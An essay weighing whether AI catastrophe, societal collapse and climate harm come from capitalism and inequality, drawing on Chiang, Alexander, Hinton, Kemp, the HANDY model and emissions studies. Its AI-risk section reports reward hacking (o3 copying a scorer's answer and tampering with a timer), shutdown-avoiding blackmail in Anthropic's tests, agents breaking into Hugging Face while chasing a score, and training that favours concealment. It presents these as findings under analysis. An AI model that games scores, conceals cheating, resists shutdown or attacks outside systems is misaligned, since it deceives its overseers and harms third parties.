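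The psychiatrist Scott Alexander accepted all this in his reply to Chiang, Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He classed companies and future AI as "non-human optimizers", along with evolution, which optimises for reproduction, and politics, which optimises for getting elected. Facebook's employees know that people enjoy meaningful friendships offline, he wrote, but the company has no incentive to act on this.

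But Alexander thought Chiang had drawn a bizarre conclusion from the likeness. Fusion power stations would resemble stars, but nobody infers from this that the power stations will never exist. He also pointed out that the theory of AI risk came from Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Silicon Valley's executives took it up later, so whatever they are projecting cannot explain its origin.

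Alexander is right about the logic, though he may be answering a stronger claim than Chiang needed. Chiang could drop the psychological claim and still say that runaway companies are doing damage today. He also argued more directly that superintelligence is so poorly defined that it could be almost anything, from a benevolent genie to a mathematician who proves theorems nobody else understands. That argument counts equally against confident predictions of doom and confidence that the system would be safe.

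Alexander had explored a different side of the comparison in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), an essay about systems that produce results nobody in them wants. He imagined a lake with a thousand fish farms, each earning $1,000 a month. The waste from each farm costs every farm on the lake $1 a month, so if they all pollute, they all earn nothing. If every farmer runs a filter, which costs $300 a month, each earns $700. Then one farmer switches his filter off. He now earns $999 and everyone else earns $699. The others soon copy him, until they all earn nothing again.

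Steve isn't especially greedy, and a kinder farmer in his place would earn $299 a month less. The example involves private owners and a market, but Alexander's other examples include arms races between states and corruption in government, which don't need either. His essay therefore supports the idea that competition can push people into disaster, but not the idea that only capitalism does this.

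Companies also differ from the imaginary paperclip machine in ways that matter for survival. They consist of people, who can refuse an order, talk to a journalist or resign, as Jacob Coxon did. They need workers and customers. Blair Fix, who writes the blog Economics from the Top Down, points out that paying people creates companies' revenue, and a firm that killed its customers would soon have no one to sell to. Companies also act slowly enough that courts, reporters and rivals usually have months or years to react. A court can dissolve a company. Most of a company's power consists of property and contracts that the state enforces, so the state can take it away. An AI system that had secretly copied itself to computers around the world would not depend on the law in this way.

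These brakes often work badly. Cigarette makers kept millions of customers for decades after the evidence that smoking causes cancer became overwhelming. The harm was immense, but the companies never made it impossible for governments to tax, restrict or sue them. A superintelligent system that people could not correct would be a different problem, even if it went wrong for a similar reason.

The two dangers could also merge. A company that replaced its staff with AI would have no employees who could resign in protest, would pay less in wages, and could make decisions far faster than any court. Apart from its speed, it would resemble Stross's "slow AI" much more closely than today's companies do.

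### How AI could be dangerous under any owner

Whether a change of owner would remove the danger depends on how an AI system could come to act against people at all. The usual explanation begins with the way developers make these systems. In WBUR's *The ‘Godfather of AI’ says we can’t afford to get it wrong* (2025), Hinton describes a neural network as a large number of pretend neurons with pretend connections between them, which start with random strengths. To make the network learn, a program has to decide whether to increase or decrease each strength. It does this with a score, a number that measures how well the network did. In simplified form, the rule is

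new strength = old strength + step size × (rise in score ÷ rise in strength)

If raising one strength by 0.01 would raise the score by 0.02, the fraction is 2. With a step size of 0.001, the program raises that strength by 0.002. It adjusts billions of connections this way, again and again. At first the score measures how well the network predicts the next piece of a text. Later it measures how much people like the network's answers, or whether the network completed a task.

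Nobody writes a goal into the system during this process. Developers choose the score, and training produces whatever pattern of strengths earns a high one. Hinton said of an AI system's linguistic knowledge that "it wasn't put in by people", as Wright (2026) quotes him, and the same goes for anything the system has come to aim at. (An aim here means only an outcome that the system's behaviour reliably tends to bring about, whether or not it has any experience of wanting it.)

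The score is a proxy, and it can come apart from what the developers intended. Suppose that they train a system to write software, and score it by the share of problems on which its program passes the tests. The system can honestly solve 70% of the problems. On the other 30% it can tamper with the tests, and the developers catch this one time in ten. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is general. Honest behaviour earns 0.70. Tampering whenever it gets stuck earns

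0.70 + 0.30 × 0.9 = 0.97

so training favours tampering. The developers could subtract a penalty, p, each time they catch it. But on a hard problem, where honesty earns nothing, tampering still pays as long as

0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × p > 0

The penalty therefore has to be more than nine times the reward for success. Even then, a system can also avoid the penalty by getting caught less often, so training might produce better concealment instead of honesty.

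A good score can also fail, because it covers only what the developers check. A system that always follows the rules would do as well in training as one that follows them only when somebody is checking. In October 2026 Hinton mentioned research suggesting that AI systems may change their behaviour when they recognise a test, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026). He took this as a possible sign of consciousness. That doesn't follow, but the behaviour matters for safety either way, because a system that behaves differently when tested can pass a test it ought to fail.

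METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, gave examples of the first problem in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one, METR asked OpenAI's model o3 to make a program run faster. Instead, o3 found the correct answer that the scoring program had already worked out, returned it as its own, and interfered with the timer. When METR asked o3 whether such behaviour fitted what the user wanted, it answered no all ten times. The model could evidently describe what the user intended, but its training hadn't made it act accordingly.

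A cheating computer program is still a long way from a threat to survival. What connects them is that many different goals make the same intermediate steps useful. Hawking credited this point to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. An extremely intelligent system would probably try to survive and acquire resources whatever it was aiming at, because for nearly any goal

P(goal achieved | system running) > P(goal achieved | system switched off)

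Extra money, computers and influence usually raise the left-hand side further. In *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, Brown reports Hinton's version of this argument, that a system able to set its own subgoals would soon aim for more control because control helps with almost everything else. This is also the best answer to Chiang's point that superintelligence could take any form, since even his solitary mathematician might want more computers to work on its theorems.

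The argument has exceptions. A system whose task ends in a minute gains little from staying on for a year, and developers can train a system to accept being switched off. Today's chatbots mostly do what people ask and don't pursue anything relentlessly. A person can accept the argument about a relentless superintelligence and still doubt that anyone will build one, because nobody would knowingly want it. But developers might build one without knowing, because they select systems for high scores and cannot yet determine a system's aims by examining its connections.

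Experiments offer some support. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), researchers at Anthropic gave 16 AI models from several companies control of an email account at an invented firm. In one scenario, the model read that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut it down. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and DeepSeek-R1, from a Chinese company, did so in 79%. We can infer very little about ordinary use from these percentages, because the researchers deliberately left the models few other options and a model may have treated the scenario as fiction. But the results show that several companies' training had failed to rule out blackmail.

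In July 2026, during a test of their hacking abilities, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) worked together to break into Hugging Face, a real website where developers share AI models. METR investigated and concluded in August that the agents' main aim seemed to be to find out how the test's scorer worked. This is another example of the gap between proxy and intention, this time affecting someone else's computers. Portfolio's *Vérfagyasztó figyelmeztetés a Nobel-díjas tudóstól* (2026) reports that Hinton compared the break-in to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. He expects a "Chernobyl" this year or next, such as an AI attack that causes serious power cuts or paralyses the financial system for a week.

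As Hinton says, the world could recover even from that disaster. The break-in is evidence that capable agents can harm outsiders in pursuit of something as trivial as a score, but not that they have lasting goals or could keep control of anything for long. A critic of capitalism could also reasonably say that the incident shows a company testing dangerous software without containing it properly. Both readings can be correct, because poor containment matters only if the software is dangerous.

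The argument about scores and subgoals applies no matter who owns the system. But the owner chooses the score, so capitalism can lead to a worse proxy for what people really want. A company that trains a chatbot to keep people talking has picked a worse proxy than one that trains it to be useful, and may have done so for the money. Even a developer with the best intentions would need a proxy, though, since nobody knows how to score "what people really want" directly.

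### Who would keep the machines running?

Sebastian Benthall asked who would pay for a rogue system's power and parts. In his 2023 post, Fix argues that this kind of question refutes the whole idea. He asks what an AI eats for breakfast. A person's breakfast depends on a long supply chain and on a metabolism that took billions of years to evolve, and AI has nothing comparable. People build and repair the data centres and supply their electricity. If they stopped, ChatGPT would last a few seconds at best. As long as AI lacks a body that can sustain and reproduce itself, he writes, "the existential risk posed by AI is precisely zero".

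Economics from the Top Down is right that current AI systems could not survive without people, and this is a good reason to doubt that any of them could replace humanity. Mines, chip factories and power grids all need people, and no robot can yet do all of that work. But Fix is too quick to conclude that AI therefore could not kill us. An engineered virus needs people to live in, and it could still wipe them out. An AI system that did something equally lethal might shut down a week later when the power failed, but that would be too late to save anyone.

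A system that planned ahead would have a reason to keep people working. Hinton said in 2023 that it might "keep us around for a while to keep the power stations running". It wouldn't need robots at first, because it could pay, deceive or persuade people to do the work. Its dependence on human labour would protect people from deliberate extermination while it lasted. Rulers have usually depended on the labour of the people they ruled, so this dependence would protect people much less from lasting disempowerment.

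Fix also says that if a bot goes rogue, people can pull the plug. In *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, the journalist Garrison Lovely argues that an AI model powerful enough to threaten humanity would probably be the most valuable thing in existence, and that unplugging the New York Stock Exchange might be easier. Capitalism could therefore get in the way of a shutdown, because the people able to carry it out may stand to lose a fortune.

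### Changing the developer

One way to test whether the danger comes from capitalism is to keep the technology the same and change who develops it. The table compares a private company with four alternatives.

| Developer | Profit for outside investors | Rivals | Alignment problem still unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private company | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Non-profit organisation | No | Yes | Yes |
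| Workers' cooperative | No | Yes | Yes |
| State programme | No | Yes, other states | Yes |
| Single worldwide project | No | No | Yes |

The last column is the same for all five developers because they would train their systems in much the same way. A cooperative's members can vote on what to build and who gets the income, but a vote can't reveal what goals a network has learned. The developers would differ in how long they could wait. A worldwide project could work on the alignment problem for twenty years before building anything dangerous, and no rival would overtake it. The cooperative would have no capitalist owners but would still have competitors, so it might be in almost as much of a hurry as the company.

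OpenAI has tried one of the alternatives, beginning in 2015 as a non-profit that promised to share its work. Fix notes that it released the code of its first two GPT language models but not of the third. In 2019 it set up a profit-making arm, because it needed far more money for computers than donors would give. This supports the people who blame the economy, since a non-profit in a market for very expensive technology found it hard to remain one. However, good intentions and a charitable legal form did not solve the technical problem while they lasted.

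The state programme has a precedent in the Soviet biological weapons programme. The United States, the leading capitalist country, gave up biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning them, then secretly expanded its own programme until it employed tens of thousands of people and could produce smallpox and anthrax in bulk. No shareholders profited from it. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. According to Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the programme, workers had removed a clogged filter, and the next shift started the machinery without it. By his account this was an oversight, whereas Steve at the fish farm switched his filter off to save $300.

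The Soviet biological weapons program shows that an economy without capitalists can build a technology capable of a global catastrophe, break a treaty to do it, and handle the result carelessly. But Soviet leaders suspected that the Americans had secretly continued their own program, so they faced competitive pressure even without a profit motive. The comparison with AI is also imperfect because biological weapons are meant to kill, whereas AI developers mostly want their systems to be useful.

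Nuclear power is closer to AI in this respect, and Hinton's own comparison provides a test. A private utility ran Three Mile Island, and a communist state ran Chernobyl, where the accident was far worse. Anyone who expects public ownership to make a technology safe has to explain Chernobyl, although two accidents prove little, especially as the reactors had very different designs.

### Mechanism, remedy and origin

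The claim that AI risk is separate from capitalism can mean that AI would cause harm in its own way, that the risk needs its own remedy, or that the risk would have arisen in any economy. The evidence is better for some of these claims than for others.

The claim about the mechanism is the strongest. Training on a proxy can produce a system with the wrong aims no matter who owns it, and it follows logically that resources and continued operation would help the system pursue those aims. Companies also pursue proxies, so part of the mechanism is familiar. An optimiser that is not made up of people and has abilities no group of people has would be new. No such system exists, so this part of the claim remains a prediction.

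The claim about the remedy is true only for inequality. For that, Hinton recommends "socialism", according to Engadget's *AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton isn't convinced good AI will triumph* (2023). For superintelligence, he recommends building systems that "really care about us", as a mother cares for her child. IBTimes UK notes that nobody has a reliable method for doing this. Neither remedy can replace the other. If the state gave every citizen an equal share in OpenAI, the company's models would be unchanged. Solving the alignment problem would make the models faithfully do what their owners wanted, which might well be to cut jobs.

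The other half of the remedy, which is about money and power, is to make developers wait until they have a method and then use it. Hinton wants an agency, like the one that approves medicines in the United States, to require companies to prove that a model does more good than harm before they release it. He compares the present approach to the handling of thalidomide, a 1950s drug that caused severe birth defects, where the lawsuits came after the damage. Portfolio reports that he also supports a plan from Finland's president, endorsed by 32 other countries, for compulsory testing, independent evaluation and shared standards. These measures would restrict what owners can do with their property without abolishing capitalism, and Hinton expects some owners to resist. The rules would also have to bind state programmes.

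The claim about the origin is the weakest. Private companies in pursuit of profit built today's leading systems, so the danger did come out of the capitalist economy, but it may not have needed capitalism to arise. Hinton said in 2023 that the development of this technology was inevitable "in the capitalist system or a system with competition between countries", and competition between countries matters as much here as capitalism. A planned economy might well have built such systems too, but later, because an official who decides to spend a fifth of the national income on computers doesn't get to keep the returns as an investor does. Capitalism may therefore have determined when the danger arrived more than whether it would. If the alignment problem takes a fixed number of years to solve, though, an earlier arrival could leave too little time to solve it.

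Lovely's position fits these judgements better than either of the simpler ones. He spent five months on a cover story for the socialist magazine Jacobin and interviewed or corresponded with about three dozen people. He came to think that the danger from superintelligence is real, that capitalism makes it worse, and that the left is wrong to leave the subject to the industry. Most of the money spent on AI, he writes, goes into making it more capable, autonomous and profitable. An obedient AI that could do any job would be the capitalist's ideal worker, because it would need no wages or bathroom breaks and have no union. If each copy cost a few dollars a day to run, companies would have a strong incentive to run billions of them and very little to stop and check what goals they were pursuing.

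He also uses the corporation analogy better than Chiang did. When his left-wing friends tell him that capitalism is the real misaligned superintelligence, he finds it "not exactly reassuring". If companies already show how much damage a powerful organisation can do by pursuing the wrong target, people should be more worried about building something more powerful that works the same way.

The main objection to Lovely is that he may be blaming capitalism for what any ambitious state would do, and the Soviet record supports this objection. A defender can reply that a government has more to lose from a disaster than a firm does. A firm that automates its workforce keeps the savings, while everyone else bears the unemployment and any catastrophe. A government has to live with the unemployment and the public anger, so it has some reason to be careful. This reply is plausible for governments that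 voters can remove, but less so for others. The Soviet authorities blamed the deaths in Sverdlovsk on contaminated meat, and no Russian leader admitted the military's role until Boris Yeltsin did in 1992, thirteen years after the deaths.

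## Does inequality make societies more likely to collapse?

Luke Kemp, a Cambridge researcher and co-author of *Democratising Risk*, thinks that rule by a few has been causing societies to collapse for about five thousand years, mostly in societies that weren't capitalist. If he is right, inequality is dangerous in any economy, and sharing wealth and power more evenly would protect people against many hazards at once. The Soviet authorities, for example, could lie about the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak for years because ordinary citizens had no power to make them answer questions.

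### Kemp's Goliaths

*Goliath's Curse*, Kemp's 2025 book, begins with some 300,000 years in which people lived mostly in small, mobile bands with no permanent rulers. They worked hard to stay equal. In a 2026 review of the book, the social scientist Ted Trainer recounts how a band would insult the meat a hunter brought home, to keep him from feeling superior. The band might kill a man who kept trying to dominate the others.

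Kemp argues that domination became possible where lootable resources, monopolisable weapons and caged land came together (*Cursed by inequality*, Fairness Foundation's 2025 synopsis of a talk he gave in London). Wheat and rice are lootable because they ripen visibly and store well, so gangs can seize them and kings can tax them. A weapon is monopolisable if a small group can keep it from everyone else, and land is caged if people can't easily leave it. Where all three conditions held, farmers could neither fight off the people who came to take their grain nor move away from them. Kemp calls the states that grew out of this "Goliaths". They arose independently in only four regions (the Near East, China, Mesoamerica and the Andes), all of which had lootable crops. In Papua New Guinea, where people grew taro and bananas, no ruling elite of this kind formed.

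The curse is that elites then use wealth to gain power and power to gain more wealth, so ordinary people have less to fall back on and less reason to defend the state. A drought or an invasion that the society would once have survived then destroys it. One of Kemp's examples is Cahokia, a city in what is now Illinois. It grew, became more unequal and built monuments for its elite, and then its people revolted and eventually left.

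According to Live Forever Club's *Global collapse looms unless inequality ends and power is fairly shared* (2025), which summarises an article in The Guardian, Kemp studied more than 400 societies over 5,000 years. His most precise figure on inequality covers only 28 premodern states, where inequality averaged 77% of the theoretical maximum. That maximum depends on how much people produce beyond what they need to survive. If they produce twice what they need, rulers can take at most half before their subjects starve. An average of 77% suggests that rulers were very greedy, but to learn whether greed brought their states down, we would need to know whether the states closest to the maximum fell sooner than the rest. Kemp acknowledges that most historical data on inequality come from wages, because few records of wealth survive.

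Trainer accepts much of this history but finds Kemp's account of how states began debatable. He complains that Kemp barely uses the word "capitalism" and doesn't treat it as the basic cause of today's problems. He also calls the book's remedies, such as taxes on wealth, naive in a society that the rich already control. The complaint about capitalism seems weak to me as a criticism of the history, since capitalism can't be the basic cause of a pattern that began with grain and bronze.

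Kemp extends his argument to the present by claiming that a few powerful groups, which he has called "agents of doom", produce the hazards that threaten everyone. He says two countries hold 85% of nuclear weapons, three firms dominate AI, and fewer than 60 companies account for 80% of greenhouse gas emissions since the Paris Agreement of 2015. These figures measure how few organisations control a hazard, not economic inequality. The Soviet Union built one of the two great nuclear arsenals while its incomes were more equal than America's. Having few organisations in control can even help, because two governments can agree on an arms treaty more easily than forty can. Kemp's argument that powerful groups aren't accountable to the public is stronger. Fossil fuel companies concealed their own climate research, and he says most people in the world want a ban on autonomous weapons, but no ban exists.

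### A model of elites and commoners

Kemp argues from historical cases. In *Human and nature dynamics (HANDY)*, Motesharrei, Rivas and Kalnay (2014) tried to capture a similar idea in four equations. They started from a standard model in which wolves multiply until they run short of rabbits. They replaced the wolves with people and the rabbits with nature, then let people store what they harvest and gave an elite control of the store.

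| Quantity | Yearly change in words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Commoners (C) | births minus deaths | b × C − m × C |
| Elites (E) | births minus deaths | b × E − n × E |
| Nature (N) | regrowth minus harvest | g × N × (K − N) − h × C × N |
| Wealth (W) | harvest minus consumption | h × C × N − f × s × C − f × k × s × E |

Here b is the birth rate, and m and n are the death rates of commoners and elites. Nature regrows at a speed set by g, up to a limit K, and h is the rate at which each commoner harvests it. Only commoners work. Each commoner normally consumes a wage s, and each member of the elite consumes k times as much. The fraction of normal consumption that the store can still supply is f, which equals 1 when the store is ample and falls towards 0 as it empties.

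The trouble comes from the death rates. In the paper's usual settings, 3% of people are born each year and 1% of well-fed people die, rising to 7% when there is no food at all. For commoners on short rations this means

m = 1% + 6% × (1 − f)

The commoner population holds steady when its death rate, m, equals the birth rate of 3%. This happens when commoners receive two-thirds of their normal wage (f = 2/3). If elites are paid 100 times as much as commoners (k = 100), they still receive about 67 times a commoner's normal wage. Their death rate is only 1% a year, so their numbers grow by 2% a year. Elites don't go short until f falls below 1/100, and by then the commoners are dying off.

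Motesharrei and colleagues ran the model with a harvest rate that would support 75,000 commoners indefinitely if there were no elites. They then added an elite that starts at a thousandth of a person, since the model allows fractions. For about 500 years nothing seems to change. The elite grows by 2% a year, though, and by then numbers about 20 people, who consume as much as 2,000 commoners. At the same rate, they would need less than 200 more years to consume as much as 75,000. The store of wealth runs down, the commoners starve, and the elites die last, even though nature has recovered by then.

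Even without elites, this society's population dies out if each commoner harvests at 5.5 times the best rate. An unequal society can also survive. One run reached a stable balance with k at 10, after the researchers raised the commoners' birth rate to 6.5% and cut the elites' to 2%. The paper describes the inequality in this run as moderate, but its equations imply that the commoners live permanently on a twelfth of their normal wage and that 6.5% of them die every year, which gives them a life expectancy of about 15 years.

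### Does the model assume its conclusion?

The anthropologist Joseph Tainter, who wrote a standard book on collapse, thought the modelling exercise worthless. In Discover's *Judging the Merits of a Media-Hyped 'Collapse' Study*, he objects that anyone who chooses a model's assumptions can easily make it give the result they want. He also says there is "no evidence that elite consumption caused ancient societies to collapse", and that societies without a hierarchy have collapsed too. World Socialist Web Site (2014) also objected that a single model for all times and places "obscures more than it elucidates".

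*Population collapse in Elite-dominated societies* (Akhavan and Yorke, 2019) later traced the collapse to an assumption about growth rates. The elites' rate is never lower than the commoners', and it is still above zero when the commoners' is zero. Such a society can't reach a stable balance, because both rates would have to be zero at the same time. The paper also proves that both groups always die out if food limits the population and the elites can't live without the commoners. This is true whatever the other details of the equations.

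Akhavan and Yorke regard this as a strength, because it identifies the feature that causes the collapse. I think it also largely confirms Tainter's objection. The model assumes that elites keep multiplying while everyone else goes hungry, and that elites' children never become commoners. Real elite families often lose their status. *The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects* (Badoual, Grammaticos and colleagues, 2026) reports that later work on the model found such downward mobility can sometimes prevent the collapse. It adds that recent research has refuted the story of a population collapse on Easter Island, which the original HANDY paper used as one of its historical examples.

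Motesharrei and colleagues called their runs "thought experiments" and regretted holding k constant, since real workers can organise and demand a larger share. But they also made the stronger claim that the results agree with the historical record. The model shows that extreme inequality could destroy a society that would otherwise last, if the rich behaved like the model's elites. But today's rich mostly own shares and property, and owning these does not use up food stores the way eating a hundred people's rations does.

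HANDY also leaves out the mechanism that matters most to Kemp, who thinks inequality makes societies less able to survive shocks. In HANDY, inequality destroys a society without any shock. In *Modeling the effects of natural disasters, wars, and migrations on sustainability* (2024), Badoual and colleagues added random shocks to HANDY's equations. They describe the long-run outcomes as fairly robust, because small shocks do not change them radically.

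### Do states grow fragile with age?

If societies lose resilience over time, old states should fall more often than young ones. Marten Scheffer and colleagues tested this in *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), using survival analysis, a method from medical research. For each age, they compared the number of states that ended with the number that had lasted that long:

risk at age t = states that ended at age t ÷ states that reached age t

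An earlier study of 42 empires had found that a state's risk of ending stayed the same as it aged. Scheffer's team used two larger datasets, one of them Kemp's, and in both the risk rose for about two centuries and then levelled off. A person's risk of dying rises much faster with age, doubling every six or seven years according to Washington State University. This is why hardly anyone lives past 100, while a few states have lasted for millennia.

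The result supports part of Kemp's account, since something does seem to wear states down over their first 200 years. But the analysis tracks age and doesn't measure inequality. Debt, exhausted soil and a swollen bureaucracy can also build up over two centuries, and the age curve doesn't separate their effects from those of inequality. The University of Exeter quotes Scheffer's comment on the findings that "perceived unfairness" may still drive discontent and violence, but the team didn't measure this. The levelling off could mean that old states had learned to cope, or that the weak ones had already gone.

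The end of a state is also a much milder event than societal collapse. The stricter version of Kemp's dataset counts a state as ended once it has lost its independence for more than 25 years, according to CSER, the Cambridge centre where he works. By that rule Scotland ended in 1707, when it united with England, but its society did not collapse. CSER planned to add the cause of each ending later, along with whether it was a collapse, a conquest or a change of dynasty. A proper test of Kemp's theory would need this information and a measure of inequality for each state.

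### Trust and elite capture today

Evidence about modern countries is better, though it concerns smaller disasters. Schmidt and Juijn (2021), in *Economic inequality and the long-term future*, asked whether slightly reducing income inequality within rich countries would reduce existential risk. They argue that inequality raises these countries' carbon emissions and may contribute to conflict. The rest of their argument is about institutions, which they compare to an immune system because a competent and trusted government helps against many kinds of hazard, including pandemics, nuclear crises, dangerous AI systems and hazards that nobody has thought of yet.

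They argue that inequality weakens this immune system in two ways. One is elite capture, in which rich people and large companies bend public institutions to their own interests. A government captured by oil or weapons companies will probably spend less on protecting everyone and be slower to regulate those companies. The other is a loss of trust. In a pandemic, many people will ignore life-saving advice if they don't believe that officials are telling the truth and that their neighbours will follow the rules too.

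*Inequality's contribution to global catastrophic risk*, a 2026 preprint by Florian Jehn, argues that inequality destroys trust and the sharing of information, which makes it harder for people to act together in any society. The preprint also argues that inequality disrupts democracies, which Jehn regards as the governments that put the most resources and foresight into preventing catastrophes.

Both halves of the argument about democracy are disputable. Douwenga, van Ham and colleagues, in *Enough is enough*, describe the evidence that inequality reduces support for democracy as mixed. The philosophers Porter and Gibbons, in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, doubt that democracy always minimises existential risk. Democracies can also be very good at creating hazards. The United States built the first nuclear weapons and is home to the leading AI companies, so its spending on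 prevention has to be weighed against the hazards it creates.

The most direct evidence comes from natural disasters. Schmidt and Juijn cite a 2005 study by the economist Matthew Kahn, who found that more equal countries have significantly lower death rates in these disasters than less equal countries with the same income per person. Jehn reports the same pattern, with the lowest death tolls in democracies that have low inequality. We would expect this if equality makes a society more resilient.

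But Kahn also found that richer countries have far fewer deaths, and wealth can matter much more than equality. Chile and Haiti, both very unequal countries, had major earthquakes within seven weeks of each other in 2010. Chile's released hundreds of times more energy and killed about 500 people, while Haiti's killed at least 100,000. Location explains part of the difference, since Haiti's earthquake struck beside the capital and Chile's struck offshore, but Chile was also much richer and had enforced strict building codes for decades.

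### Which way does the cause run?

Comparisons between countries can mislead in two ways. One is reverse causation: bad government may produce inequality, because weak institutions let powerful people enrich themselves. Schmidt and Juijn accept that the influence probably runs in both directions. The other is confounding, where something else causes both inequality and bad government. Dependence on oil, for example, may leave a country with a very rich ruling family and careless building inspectors. Taxing the family more heavily would then reduce inequality without making buildings safer.

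Strong correlations do not remove either problem. Schmidt and Juijn mention a correlation of up to 0.95 between income inequality in the United States and political polarisation in the House of Representatives. Any two things that rose steadily over the same decades will be strongly correlated, even if they are unrelated. Schmidt and Juijn say this correlation probably reflects some reverse causation or confounding.

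Their argument is also a chain, and effects shrink along a chain. Suppose that inequality has half of its possible effect on trust, trust has half of its possible effect on public institutions, and institutions have half of their possible effect on existential risk. (These numbers are invented.) The effect of inequality on existential risk through this route would be

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125

or one-eighth of the possible effect, even though every link is fairly strong. Other routes would add to it.

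Greater equality could even increase the risk in one way, by speeding up economic growth. Schmidt and Juijn think equality is somewhat more likely to speed up growth in rich countries than to slow it down. Faster growth may bring dangerous technology sooner and leave less time to make it safe, though it also pays for vaccines and green energy. They couldn't settle which effect is larger. The study they trust most on growth, by the economist Federico Cingano, found that inequality slows growth when the poorest 40% fall behind, not when the very rich get richer. If the same holds for resilience, which nobody seems to have shown, helping poor households would do more for survival than reducing the number of billionaires.

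Schmidt and Juijn call their conclusion somewhat speculative, but I think they are right about the direction of the effect. Inequality could plausibly increase the risk of catastrophe in several ways, and there are few ways it could reduce that risk. The size of the effect is unknown and could be small.

### The case for rich donors

Inequality may also protect people, because wealthy donors pay for a significant part of the research on catastrophic risks, including work on AI safety that few governments were willing to fund. Schmidt and Juijn give the example of Open Philanthropy, whose money came mainly from a co-founder of Facebook. In a more equal world, some of this work might never have started. A related argument is that it is easier for rich people to be patient, so a government under their influence might plan further ahead.

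Schmidt and Juijn reply that modest cuts in income inequality would still leave plenty of people with large fortunes. Donors also don't need to control the government to give money away. As for patience, lobbyists usually have to seize brief opportunities, which makes it hard to follow a careful plan over decades, and the industries that lobby most effectively tend to want profits soon. Handing power to an elite in the hope that it will be far-sighted is also risky, because voters may be unable to take that power back.

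The reply works well for the small changes that Schmidt and Juijn have in mind, but not for Kemp's proposal to cap personal wealth at $10 million. No donor under such a cap could fund a research field alone. The state would have to take over, and it might not choose the same causes, since voters have rarely demanded work on unfamiliar dangers. However, donors have also made some bad bets. Tech billionaires helped to found OpenAI in the hope of making AI safer, and it is now one of the main competitors in the AI race.

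### From collapse to extinction

None of the collapses in Kemp's history came close to killing everyone. In HANDY, the commoners and elites all die, but Akhavan and Yorke point out that archaeologists use the word "collapse" more loosely, for any population that becomes quite small. The HANDY paper quotes an estimate that at least 90% of the Maya population disappeared after the year 800, but several million Maya live in Mexico and Central America today. Survivors of a collapse could often move away or go back to farming for themselves. Kemp thinks many were better off because nobody took their grain any more, although he concedes that the fall of Rome did not liberate people everywhere.

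He believes this changed after about 1950. A modern city depends on distant farms, which depend on fuel, fertiliser and spare parts from other continents. Few of its residents could feed themselves if deliveries stopped, and a breakdown in one region can spread to others, like the tied-together ladders that Arnscheidt and colleagues imagine. The Fairness Foundation synopsis states that "there is nowhere left to walk away from collapse". This is a good argument that a future collapse could become a global catastrophe, but a weaker one for extinction, because some people still grow their own food and trade links that spread a famine can also bring relief.

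Modern weapons are the more plausible route to extinction. A Roman emperor who lost control could burn a few cities, but a government that loses control today may leave nuclear warheads or dangerous viruses poorly guarded. The Australian Treasury (2026) has published an argument that modern economies may be better at creating dangerous capabilities than at building the safeguards to control them. If so, even a brief collapse could be very dangerous, because safeguards need constant attention while weapons can sit in storage for years. A worldwide collapse would probably also shut the chip factories and data centres that advanced AI needs, which would reduce the danger from AI while increasing others.

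When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, it had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads, spread over several of the countries that replaced it. Its collapse fits Kemp's theory badly if inequality means only unequal incomes, since Soviet incomes were fairly equal and Russian inequality rose sharply after the collapse. The theory fits better if inequality includes political power, as Kemp intends, because a small group in the Communist Party held nearly all of that power. But in that case, distributing money more equally wouldn't have been enough to prevent the collapse.

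No nuclear warhead went off when the Soviet Union collapsed. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the warheads on their territory, and the United States spent heavily to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons and to find civilian work for the scientists who had built them. This was possible because the rest of the world was still functioning. If the whole world economy collapsed at once, no outside country could pay for such work.

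## Do inequality and capitalism make climate change more dangerous?

Climate change strains every economy at the same time, so it could contribute to a worldwide breakdown in which no country is left to send help. People who blame the rich or capitalism for climate change usually argue that rich people produce most of the emissions, that the pursuit of profit makes emissions grow, and that the owners of fossil fuels stop governments from acting. Any one of these claims could be true without the others.

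### Who emits?

In *High-income groups disproportionately contribute to climate extremes worldwide*, Schöngart, Nicholls and colleagues estimated in 2025 how much recent warming the world's richest people had caused. They took the record of global emissions, removed everything the richest 10% had emitted between 1990 and 2019, and fed what remained into a simple climate model. The group's contribution is the difference between the two results:

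contribution = warming with the group's emissions − warming without them

The world warmed by about 0.61°C between 1990 and 2020. Repeating the subtraction for smaller groups gave these results:

| Group | Warming caused | Share of the total | Multiple of the average person's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richest 10% | 0.40°C | 65% | 6.5 |
| Richest 1% | 0.12°C | 20% | 20 |
| Richest 0.1% | 0.05°C | 8% | 77 |

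If everyone had emitted like the richest 10% of humanity, there would have been 2.9°C of extra warming since 1990, compared with hardly any if everyone had emitted like the poorest half. But the richest 10% is about 800 million people, including many ordinary households in Europe and North America as well as the billionaires. The estimate leaves out emissions from farming, forestry and other land use.

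The result depends on whether emissions are assigned to consumers or owners. When a steelworks burns coal to make steel for a car, the emissions can be assigned to the driver who bought the car or to the shareholders who own the steelworks. Schöngart and colleagues assign most emissions to consumers, and assign owners only those that come from building new productive capital, such as factories. *Climate Inequality Report 2025* (Chancel, Mohren and colleagues, 2025) compares this kind of accounting with a method that assigns owners everything their firms emit. The richest 1% of the world's people account for 15% of emissions under the first method and 41% under the second. In the United States, the share of the richest 10% rises from 24% to 72%.

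Part of that jump comes from using a smaller total. The ownership method covers only the 58% of emissions that come from privately owned firms and assets, and omits household heating, private cars and government property. The 41% is therefore about 24% of all emissions (0.41 × 0.58), still well above 15%. In *Global inequalities in ownership-based carbon footprints*, Chancel and Rehm (2025) also allocated all emissions, including the omitted ones. The richest 10% then accounted for about 60%, compared with roughly 47% by consumption.

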